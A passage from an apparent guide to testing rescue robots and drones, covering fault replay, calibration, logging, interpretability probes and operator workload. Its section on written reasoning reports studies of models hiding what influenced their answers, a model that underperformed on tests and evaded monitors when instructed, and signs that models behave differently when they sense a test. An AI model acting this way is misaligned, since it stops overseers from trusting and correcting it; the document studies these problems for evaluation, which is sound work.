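Before doing this, testers have to work out which errors matter to the next stage. A survivor's position that is wrong by two metres may be good enough for an alert to the coordinator but useless to a robot in a narrow corridor. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often prediction errors of different sizes made a simulated self-driving system fail. On average, about 1% of 0.1-metre errors in the predicted movement of other road users led to a failure of the whole system, compared with 45% of one-metre errors.

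**An incomplete or incorrect world model.** An incorrect model contradicts the facts, while an incomplete one may match them in every entry but lack information needed for a good decision. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car that decides how to brake from its wheels' grip and might brake much better on ice if it also knew the temperature. The information may also be too coarse. Knowing that it has rained in the past week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour.

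The test starts by correcting every existing entry in the model. Suppose the robot's map marks each square of floor as passable or blocked. If the robot still drives onto a weak floor when every square is marked correctly, and its planner works as specified, the model probably lacks a necessary fact, such as how much weight the floor can bear. A replay alone can't confirm this, because the planner has no means of using a load limit, so the developers have to build a version that can use one and see whether it chooses better. Sparrow and colleagues advise looking for such gaps early in development, since closing one may require a new sensor. The Uber car had such a gap. Even with the pedestrian's position correct, its model no longer held the earlier positions that would have shown her crossing.

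A detector that has learned from labelled examples can fail because of a bad algorithm or bad training data, even if its code has no errors. In an example from Sparrow and colleagues, a system that has learned about cats from pictures of house cats and tigers does badly with cougars. To find out which is at fault, developers can change the data and the algorithm separately. As an illustration, a detector might find 60% of half-buried survivors. If the same algorithm finds 85% after training on more pictures of half-buried people, and a different algorithm trained on the old pictures finds 63%, the data were the main problem. Haugh and colleagues add coding errors as a third possibility, which developers should rule out before they pay for new data.

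Rare events make this comparison unreliable. Developers with few pictures of buried survivors often use each one many times in training. They may then check the detector by cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Sparrow and colleagues warn that this has limited value for rare events because the repeated cases make all the test sets look alike. It is safer to test the detector on buildings kept entirely out of the training data, so that it cannot succeed by recognising familiar rubble.

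### How far to trust a replay

Replay has performed well in simulation, where the true state of the world is always available. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the module they blamed with the correct output, 89.2% of the failures attributed to perception and 89.3% of those attributed to prediction disappeared. The figure was 100% for planning and control, but this is weaker evidence because the replacement there was immediate braking, which would prevent many collisions whatever their cause.

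These failures came from a search designed to produce errors in one module at a time. Wang and colleagues also ran two existing test generators that look for any kind of failure, and 237 of the 363 resulting failures did not fit the definition of a fault in a single module. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns software for heavy vehicles, cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems where failures often spanned several components, even when the repair affected a single file. Testers should therefore try substitutions in combination as well as one by one. A successful substitution shows that correcting that stage would have been enough to prevent the failure, but correcting another stage might have been enough too.

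A replay of recorded data is valid only until the machine would have moved differently. Porter and colleagues point out that a drone unsure about an object can fly round it for a better view. If a corrected world model makes the drone turn left where it originally turned right, the recording has no images of what it would have seen. After the turn, testers need a simulator or another live run. Simulators allow a wider search for causes. *ROCAS* (2024) re-runs simulated driving accidents with changes to physical objects and software settings. In one case, it singled out a red truck ahead of the car, then the perception module, then the threshold for braking. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* uses only the recording of the incident, because many real incidents have no simulated scenario to re-run. This makes it easier to apply, but it does not check its explanations with a re-run.

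Chance can also mislead a tester, so the test team should replay the event several times before changing anything, to see whether the failure recurs. The log should include the starting values of any random number generators. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a tool that identified the right component in every case of a benchmark built from real bugs and deliberately inserted faults. It did not always find the exact faulty message, possibly because of random differences between runs. The benchmark was also easier than a real accident, where nobody knows the fault in advance.

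Testers can make substitutions in a running machine too. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends an interface through which they can alter sensor readings, insert software faults and override algorithms, but notes that such interventions may miss some of the complexity of real conditions. Porter and colleagues propose testing each module alone with artificial inputs, then testing modules together in longer and longer chains, because modules that work separately may still fail together.

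### Checking the drone's confidence

A confidence of 0.9 should mean that the drone is right nine times out of ten. Testers can check this whenever they know the truth about each report. Let pᵢ be the confidence the drone gave to report i, and let oᵢ be 1 if there was a survivor and 0 if there was not. Over N reports, the Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

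Zero is perfect, and a drone that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The expected calibration error looks only at whether confidence matches accuracy. Testers sort the reports into groups with similar confidence. If group b has n_b reports, an average confidence of conf_b and a share of correct reports of acc_b, then

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |acc_b − conf_b|.

As an illustration, suppose the drone makes 50 reports at 0.9, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 30 are right. The first group has an accuracy of 0.7, which is 0.2 below its confidence, and the second group's accuracy matches its confidence exactly. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, a correct report at 0.9 contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. At 0.6 the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. The score is therefore

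(35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.245.

If the developers relabelled the 0.9 reports as 0.7, the calibration error would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.225. The remaining 0.225 reflects how poorly the drone separates survivors from debris, which relabelling cannot change. Testers therefore need both measures. A drone that gave every report a confidence of 0.65 would have no calibration error, since 65 of the 100 reports are right, but the coordinator could not use those confidence values to decide which report to check first.

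If the drone's 0.9 were accurate, seven or fewer of ten reports would be correct about 7% of the time, so seven out of ten is weak evidence of overconfidence. The same proportion in a larger sample is stronger evidence. With 50 reports, about 45 should be correct, and a result as low as 35 would be very unlikely. The calibration error also depends on how testers group the reports, and even a perfectly calibrated drone will usually show some error in a small sample.

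An overall figure can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the drone's reports at 0.8 are right 95% of the time in clear air and 65% in smoke. If half come from smoke, they are right 80% of the time overall and the calibration error is zero, although 0.8 is too low in clear air and too high in smoke. Testers should calculate the measures separately for each condition that matters to the mission. They also have to count missed survivors separately, because a person the drone never reported has no confidence figure to check.

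### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's confidence is least reliable when the input is unlike anything in its training data. A classifier that has learned only "person", "animal" and "debris" typically divides its confidence among those three, whatever is in the picture. It may give a hot water tank a confidence of 0.95 for "person" because the tank resembles a person more than it resembles an animal or debris.

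Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. One method measures how far a new image lies from the training images, using the numerical features that the network calculates for each image. It misses differences that those features do not capture. Another method runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement as a warning, but networks trained on the same images may make the same mistake. A third trains a network to reconstruct ordinary images and raises a warning when a reconstruction is poor. It can miss unfamiliar images that are simple enough to reconstruct well, such as a screen full of even grey smoke.

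How well these checks work depends heavily on how different the new input is. Telling a street scene from an X-ray is fairly easy, but a rescue drone is more likely to meet a subtler change, such as a slightly different kind of dust on an otherwise familiar thermal image, and that is much harder to detect. Even for the newest methods, a high score on one set of unfamiliar images does not establish how well they will do on another, and nobody can collect examples of everything the developers failed to foresee. A test team can get a more realistic measure by leaving a whole condition, such as heavy smoke, out of the training data and then counting how often the check detects it.

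False alarms need equal attention because most inputs are familiar. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the check catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it raises 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Fewer than one warning in six is then correct.

A warning also has to change what the machine does. The Uber system classified the pedestrian as an unknown object several times, but it treated unknown objects as stationary and did not consider them possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. A more cautious rule might have slowed the car until the classification settled, though it would also cause more needless braking.

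### What logging costs

Raw input takes up most of the space. Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 30 images a second fills about 670 gigabytes an hour. A world model of 200 objects, at 100 bytes each and ten updates a second, fills about 0.7 gigabytes an hour. A radio link of 10 megabits a second can carry 4.5 gigabytes an hour, which is enough for the world model and the decisions but not for the video, so the drone has to store its raw images on board. Compression greatly reduces the volume, but the usual methods discard detail, and a detector that failed on the original image may succeed on the compressed copy. Testers should check that compressed recordings reproduce known failures before relying on them.

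Many recorders save space by overwriting old images unless an event, such as an alert or a hard landing, triggers a save. These recorders can lose the images of missed survivors, because flying past someone without detecting them doesn't trigger a save. In an exercise, testers can set the recorder to save everything near the dummies. On real missions, they can save random samples and keep all images until the search of the building is over.

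Extra storage and processing also add weight and use power, which leaves a small drone with less time in the air. Porter and colleagues suggest recording widely early in testing, when nobody knows which variables matter, and cutting back to a core set once the machine is in service. The design should let testers switch the other channels back on after an accident or an update. Sparrow and colleagues want measurements to start early and continue through every phase of development, because testers need the older data to see how the machine's behaviour has changed.

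The guidebook warns that observing running software usually takes processing time, and even a small delay can build up. Suppose the drone receives an image every 100 milliseconds and needs 92 milliseconds to process it. If logging adds 12, each image takes 104 milliseconds, and after a minute the drone is more than two seconds behind unless it skips images. Testers can detect this by running the same exercises with logging on and off and timing the drone from outside. The simplest remedy is to leave the core logging on permanently.

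### Agreeing access before the machine exists

None of this is possible if the manufacturer keeps the software closed. Porter and colleagues report that the programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions, or to let them install instruments, to protect the algorithms. A machine's stages can therefore be clear to its developer but hidden from everyone who has to evaluate it. The guidebook adds that manufacturers may withhold important data as proprietary, or supply it in their own formats and with their own labels, which outsiders cannot easily interpret.

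Testers without access to the decision software can still vary the inputs and watch the outputs. Porter and colleagues consider this a poor substitute because it takes very large amounts of realistic data, which are hard to obtain for a machine that chooses where to go. They recommend that the government secure rights to the decision software and the data it produces, and formally require built-in recording. They admit that manufacturers have good reason to resist and that the Defense Department has usually lost this argument.

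The buyer has the most leverage before signing the contract, and adding a record later may mean rewriting part of the software and repeating tests. For the rescue team, the contract should name the records in the first table, their format and the accuracy of their timestamps. It should also let testers replay events with changed values and let the buyer keep the data. Porter and colleagues would add security requirements, because an adversary might reconstruct part of the system by reading the logs, or corrupt later training or tests by altering them.

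A manufacturer may offer a feature that explains the machine's decisions in plain language instead of giving testers access to its software. Haugh and colleagues see promise in machines that report their own reasons, but insist that testers verify those reports against measurements of the internal state. If the drone reports that it ignored a warm object because the object was too small to be a person, testers need the recorded size and the rule the software applied to check that explanation.

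## Reading the internal state of learned models

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a single large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. These robots keep no list of detected objects or rejected routes that testers could use to check a machine's explanation. If the rescue team's ground robot works this way and the coordinator types "fetch the person by the north stairwell", the software splits the text and the image into small pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network adds corrections to these lists, and the last layers convert them into motor commands. The numbers at each layer are called the network's activations.

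No engineer assigned meanings to the network's activations. Training adjusted the network until its movements matched demonstrations, and whatever it stores about a survivor's position is typically spread over many numbers, each of which also helps to represent other things. Even a complete log of the activations may therefore have no single entry for the survivor. The log can also become very large. For example, recording 18 layers of 2,048 two-byte numbers ten times a second produces about 2.7 gigabytes an hour if the software averages over the tokens, or about 2,100 gigabytes an hour if it stores 800 tokens separately.

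If a network outputs only movements, testers can read its internal state only from its activations. A language model, which a rescue team might use to rank survivors or plan a search, can also write out its reasoning and give a confidence estimate.

### Written reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An assistant on the coordinator's console might recommend the survivor in the stairwell and write that she is bleeding heavily and close to the robot. This chain of thought resembles the decision log that a neural network otherwise lacks, but it is faithful only if it includes the factors that determined the recommendation.

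In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given this answer before, and an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a more detailed account isn't necessarily more honest.

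Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The answer switched to the hinted one in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly. The rate also varied by hint, from 79.4% for a stolen answer key to only 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer. Chance may explain some of this difference, because an answer that changed for another reason and happened to match the hint would count as an unacknowledged influence. Such coincidences matter most for hints that rarely work.

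The two studies' figures are hard to compare. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. The scoring method alone can change the rate substantially. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An alternative method searched for words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For hints that cited an expert, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rate of 53.9% and the alternative method gave 97.3%. Young did not have people label a sample to check which was more accurate.

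The rescue team's testers can run the same kind of experiment by adding a remark that should not matter, such as a senior officer's guess about who needs help first, and checking whether the ranking changes and whether the reasoning mentions the remark. They should save both the full reasoning and the message on the coordinator's screen. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

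Models also give unfaithful accounts when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found them on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason did better but still gave some unfaithful accounts. When the assistant mentions bleeding but not the officer's guess, that is some evidence that bleeding affected its answer but very little evidence that the guess didn't. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that incomplete reasoning can still be highly informative for detecting bad behaviour.

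How much the reasoning reveals can change from one model to the next. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it was harder to tell from the text what the model was doing. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on certain sabotage tasks. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease "substantial".

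OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and overall Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. So a model can behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to check. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on the chain of thought alone.

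Some experts expect the problem to grow. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its computation before it writes anything. The experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read the reasoning steps at all. A test team that relies on written reasoning should therefore repeat the planted-remark experiment whenever the supplier changes the model.

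### Confidence stated in words

Testers can also ask a language model how likely it is to be right, and check its estimates with the calibration measures they use for the drone's detector. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, but later work found that they tend to be overconfident when they have to give their confidence as a number. A rescue involves many steps, so the coordinator needs to know the chance that the whole task will succeed.

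In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that took up to about 15 minutes each. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The table includes the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

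| Model | Estimate after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The agents' estimates of their chances of success were far too high and barely separated successes from failures. They were no better after the agent had seen the finished code, and possibly worse, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Estimates fell during the work in 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but by about as much in tasks that succeeded as in tasks that failed. Asking several models is not much of a safeguard either, because in 87% of cases all three agreed beforehand on whether the task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

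Telling the agent to look for faults before it gave its estimate reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad work. A standard statistical correction, with no extra review, reduced GPT's error to 0.01. As with the drone's relabelled reports, the correction makes the estimates accurate on average but doesn't help anyone identify the failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models, which testers would have to measure separately.

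*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for long tasks. Halfway through, agents stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Their confidence predicted the outcome only weakly until near the end, regardless of which of three ways they were asked for it. A warning that late may not leave enough time to send another robot.

Training may improve early estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to match their stated confidence to the outcome of a whole task, and reports that this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of whether it would succeed across several environments. A rescue team would need many completed missions to train an agent this way. Most would have to be simulated, so testers would still have to check the trained agent's confidence in real exercises.

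### Training a probe

An activation probe is a small classifier, or a formula for a quantity such as distance, that a developer trains to read one property from a network's activations. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, built one that estimates how much of its task a robot still has to do. They fed recordings of 300 successful simulated tasks into π0.5, an openly available vision-language-action model, and saved its activations at each moment. Averaging over the tokens gave a list of numbers z. They labelled each list with the share of the task remaining, 1 − t/T, where t is the time elapsed and T is the length of that recording. Linear regression then found weights w and a constant b so that

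w·z + b ≈ 1 − t/T.

The researchers left the robot's own network unchanged. They trained the probe on 80% of the recordings and used the rest to set an alarm threshold. During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate of the share of the task remaining with the share expected from the average length of successful runs. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the threshold. For example, if successful runs average 60 seconds, half the task should remain after 30 seconds, so a probe reading of 0.8 would mean that the robot is well behind.

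In 600 new simulated runs, half of them failures, the probe's AUROC was 0.91. It stayed high on kinds of task that were not in the probe's training data. However, most of the probe's warnings came late, which AUROC does not measure. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful runs caused a false alarm, the probe detected none of the failures in the first quarter of the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

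Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the probe on a laboratory robot arm, with 20 runs for each of six tasks. Its AUROC for identifying the moments after a failure ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. They report an average of 0.78, although the mean of the six figures is 0.72. The result for each task is rough because there were so few runs. When they left coffee pouring out of the training data, the probe's AUROC on that task rose to 0.84.

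A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the image-and-text model from which π0.5 was built, which has had no training on robot actions. The PaliGemma probe explained 69% of the variation in progress during successful runs, compared with 83% for the π0.5 probe. Much of what the probe reads is therefore available from the picture, even without training on robot actions. Another check is to assign the labels at random and train the probe again. If it still does well, its accuracy reflects the flexibility of the probe more than the contents of the network.

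### Decoding a fact does not show that the robot uses it

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested whether robots act on the information that a probe can find. They kept the scene unchanged but altered the instruction to ask for a different object, also visible and within reach. Probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly from the activations of two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. On real robots, π0.5 picked up the newly requested object in 5.8% of trials and the original one in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%.

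Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction contributed relatively little to the robots' actions, though the models did respond to language. On one set of simulated tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98% to 12%. The researchers point out that robot training data often pair a scene with the same task repeatedly, so a network can learn to choose its target from the scene, but they do not claim to have established the cause.

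This kind of error could be dangerous on the rescue team. Suppose the coordinator redirects the robot from one survivor to another, and her screen displays the target that a probe has decoded. The screen shows the new survivor because the instruction has reached the network, but the robot continues towards the first, so she would be reassured when she should press stop.

### Changing the activations

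Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the activations that encode it and observing what the robot does. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses this method to distinguish activations that determine which object a robot selects from those that determine where it reaches.

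For the rescue robot, a tester might record a run in which survivor A lies on the right, then patch its activations into a run in which A lies on the left and B on the right. In both runs, the robot is told to go to A. If the copied activations encode the survivor's location, the robot should go right. If they encode the survivor's identity, it should still go left. It would also go left if the patch had no effect, so the tester needs further runs with different instructions and positions. The study combines three comparisons because each explanation predicts a different pattern across them.

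*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) counts a feature in a robot model as a mechanism only if injecting it produces the expected change in a full run, even if it greatly changes the activations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that the layers whose activations change most under a new instruction do not necessarily have the most effect on the action. It also found that a quicker approximation to patching can understate the effect, so testers should confirm important results with the full method.

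### Representations that a model can put into words

A probe finds only the property that its developer trained it to find. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs no such labels, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens turns a language model's activations into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. They measured how a small change in the activations h at a given layer affects the final layer, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. The lens then calculates

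softmax(W · norm(J·h)),

where norm rescales the numbers, W converts them into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

When the model processes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that represents "spider" with the corresponding part for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

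A model may use a piece of information for one task but not another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When they asked it to name the language of the passage or a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered as if the passage were in French. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens found "Spanish" in the activations in every case, so testers could not tell from the reading alone which answers depended on it. They therefore have to repeat the causal test for each kind of decision that matters.

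The lens reads only about 6% to 7% of the variation in the activity that represents a concept, but that part had most of the influence on what the model reported. When the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping this part for that of another item brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Anthropic says that suppressing these representations left Claude able to speak fluently and recall simple facts, but impaired more complex reasoning.

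A failed swap is harder to interpret. In a test of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and number swaps failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers in activations that the lens does not read, or the lens may be using the wrong pattern for them. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss "unstable floor" even if the model represents that concept clearly.

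During safety tests, the lens also sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the activations, and suppressing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the tests had not revealed. If similar words appeared in a rescue planner's activations whenever dummies stood in for survivors, testers would have reason to doubt that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

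### From research models to working teams

Monitoring of language models is already part of a commercial product. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for its customers with a system that parallels its internal one, which also covers the chain of thought. The robot evidence comes from simulators and laboratories. Jiang and colleagues worked with six real scenes, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their probe in 120 runs on one arm. These studies did not include an operator responding to a probe's warning while doing other work. They show that activations can contain useful signals, but not how much those signals would help a rescue coordinator.

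Researchers are also trying to correct robots through their activations. *RoboIRS* (2026) compares a robot model's activations in successful and failed runs and uses the difference to push the model towards the successful pattern while the robot works. This makes the instrument part of the control software. Testers would need to evaluate the robot with the correction switched on, since it might behave differently from the version they had already approved.

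Even a probe that only reads needs retesting when the robot's software changes. Jiang and colleagues found that further training rearranged how their models represented objects and scenes, though new probes could still read both. An old probe might give wrong readings after such an update, and the readings might not show the error.

### Which evidence to use

The choice depends on what the coordinator or the tester needs to find out.

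| Question | Evidence to use | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant take the survivor's bleeding into account? | Full written reasoning | Remove the bleeding from the input and see whether the ranking changes |
| Did a superior's guess affect the ranking? | Runs with and without the guess | Repeat both, since answers can change by chance |
| Should the coordinator review this plan? | Stated confidence, corrected against past outcomes | Whether it separates successes from failures this early in the task |
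| Is the robot falling behind? | Activation probe for progress | Share of failures it detects in time, for each task |
| Which survivor is the robot going to? | Its movements and planned path; a probe only as a supplement | Whether changing the decoded target changes the robot's destination |
| Why did it choose that survivor? | Activation patching | Whether the effect appears in full runs |

Probes and patching require access to the model's activations, so the contract should include activations in its list of records and give the team the right to retest probes after every update. If the team can reach the model only through an online service, testers can use only the model's stated confidence, any reasoning the supplier lets them see, and changes to the input.

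## Measuring the operator's workload, attention and grasp of the situation

No log records what the coordinator noticed or how hard she was working, so testers have to infer both from her answers to questions, her performance, her behaviour and her body's responses. They usually want to know about her workload, situation awareness, fatigue and attention. Fatigue is a loss of ability to perform that builds up with long periods of work or too little sleep. Attention is the selection of some things to process at the expense of others.

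These states can change independently. At four in the morning, when both machines are searching and she has nothing to decide, she may have a low workload and be nearly asleep. An hour later she may be wide awake but concentrating so hard on one survivor that she loses track of the drone.

| State | Questionnaire | Task performance | Behaviour | Physiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index; Bedford scale | Speed and errors on a second, low-priority task | Postponed minor tasks; shorter radio replies | Pupil size, heart rate variability, brain activity |
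| Fatigue | Sleepiness ratings; hours slept | Reaction-time test | Long blinks; a drooping head | Slower brain rhythms |
| Attention | Questions about what she was thinking of | Share of planted signals she notices | Direction of gaze; windows she opens | The brain's response as her eyes settle on something |
| Situation awareness | Ratings of her own understanding | Questions with known answers | Unprompted reports of changes | No direct signal, only estimates from several sensors |

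### Ratings and second tasks

The NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is the best-known workload questionnaire. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100, with poor performance scoring high. In the full version, they also go through the 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. If a person picked scale i on wᵢ occasions and rated it rᵢ, then

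workload = (1/15) × Σ wᵢrᵢ.

Suppose the coordinator rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, and picks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times in the pairwise comparisons. Her weighted score is 970/15, or about 65. Many testers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which here is about 48, so a test report has to state which version was used.

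A total can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), keeping track of more of the situation took more effort, but people were less frustrated and thought they had performed better. Testers should therefore keep the six ratings as well as the total. The Bedford scale is quicker because people give only one workload rating, from 1 to 10. Its steps are uneven, so the difference between 2 and 3 may not equal the difference between 7 and 8.

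Performance on the main task is a poor guide to workload because people can try harder to keep it up. If the number of alerts doubles and the rescue coordinator still handles them all, her results stay the same while her spare capacity shrinks. Testers can measure that capacity with a second task, such as switching off a light whenever it comes on. The slower she responds to the light, the less capacity she has left. She has to put the rescue first, or the light will add to the workload the testers are trying to measure.

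The usual performance measure for fatigue is the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, in which signals appear at unpredictable moments and a person presses a button as soon as they see each one. Slow and missed responses become more common after lost sleep. The short version takes three minutes, which is practical before a shift but not during a rescue.

### Asking what she knows

Testers can ask the coordinator to rate her own awareness. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does this with questions about the demands of the situation, the attention she could give it and how well she understood it. However, she may not know that she has missed something important, and then her rating will be too high.

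In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers freeze the exercise without warning, blank the operator's screens, ask her questions at three levels and compare her answers with the facts. They might ask which floor the robot is on (perception), which survivor is in most danger (comprehension), and whether the drone will have to recharge before it finishes the floor (projection). *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024) used the method with tasks from a nuclear power plant. Operators wrote down the approximate pressure and temperature, then located the fault.

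For a human-machine team, each answer needs two scores, one against the ground truth and one against what the machines displayed. If the map shows the robot in the wrong place and the coordinator reports that position, her awareness of the display is good and the error is in the map. With only the ground-truth score, an evaluator would attribute that error to her.

One freeze gives only a rough measurement. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, had 31 people run a simulated aircraft's systems for 24 minutes, with a freeze every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. At each freeze, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six per level, from a bank of 91. Someone who guesses has an 11% chance of getting at least five out of six right, so the researchers averaged each score with those of the trials before and after it. They also adjusted the scores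 for difficulty. If a share p of all the answers to a question were correct, a correct answer earned 1 − p points and a wrong one lost p points, so people lost more for wrongly answering a question that nearly everyone else got right.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the main alternative to SAGAT, leaves the task running and the screens on. A tester first asks whether the operator is ready for a question, and the time she takes to accept indicates her workload. The tester then asks the question and times the answer. Someone who knows where the robot is, or where to find it on the map, answers faster than someone who has to search. SPAM suits jobs in which people rely on displays instead of memory, and testers can use it when the task can't be paused. But the question adds to a busy operator's workload and can draw her attention to something she had overlooked. She may also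 answer slowly only because she is giving a command.

### What the sensors pick up

Sensors can record continuously without the operator having to answer questions. The delays in the table are typical, and actual delays depend partly on the equipment and the calculation.

| Sensor | What it picks up | Delay | What else changes the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracker | Direction of gaze, blinks, pupil size | Hundredths of a second for gaze; about a second for the pupil | Brightness, glasses, a slipped headset, emotion |
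| Electrocardiogram | Time between heartbeats | One beat for heart rate; about one to five minutes for its variability | Breathing, talking, climbing stairs, heat, caffeine |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp from large groups of brain cells active together | Milliseconds for the voltage; several seconds for a usable estimate | Eye and jaw muscles, head movement, sweat, drowsiness |
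| Near-infrared imaging (fNIRS) | Changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface, using light shone through the scalp | About five seconds to the peak | Blood flow in the scalp, blood pressure, breathing, hair, movement |
| Skin conductance | Activity of the sweat glands | One to several seconds | Temperature, humidity, exertion, any strong emotion |

An eye tracker gives the most direct evidence about attention, but people can look at an icon without taking it in. Smith and colleagues combined eye tracking with EEG to get closer to how the brain processes what a person looks at. They took the EEG from 200 milliseconds before each fixation, the moment when the gaze settles, to 300 milliseconds after it, and averaged the brain's response over many fixations. Because the result is an average over a period, it would not show whether the coordinator registered one particular alert.

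Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, often decreases under mental load. One common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. If four intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 40, and the RMSSD is about 51 milliseconds. Four intervals are far too few for a stable value, and a brief overload may end before the software has recorded enough of them.

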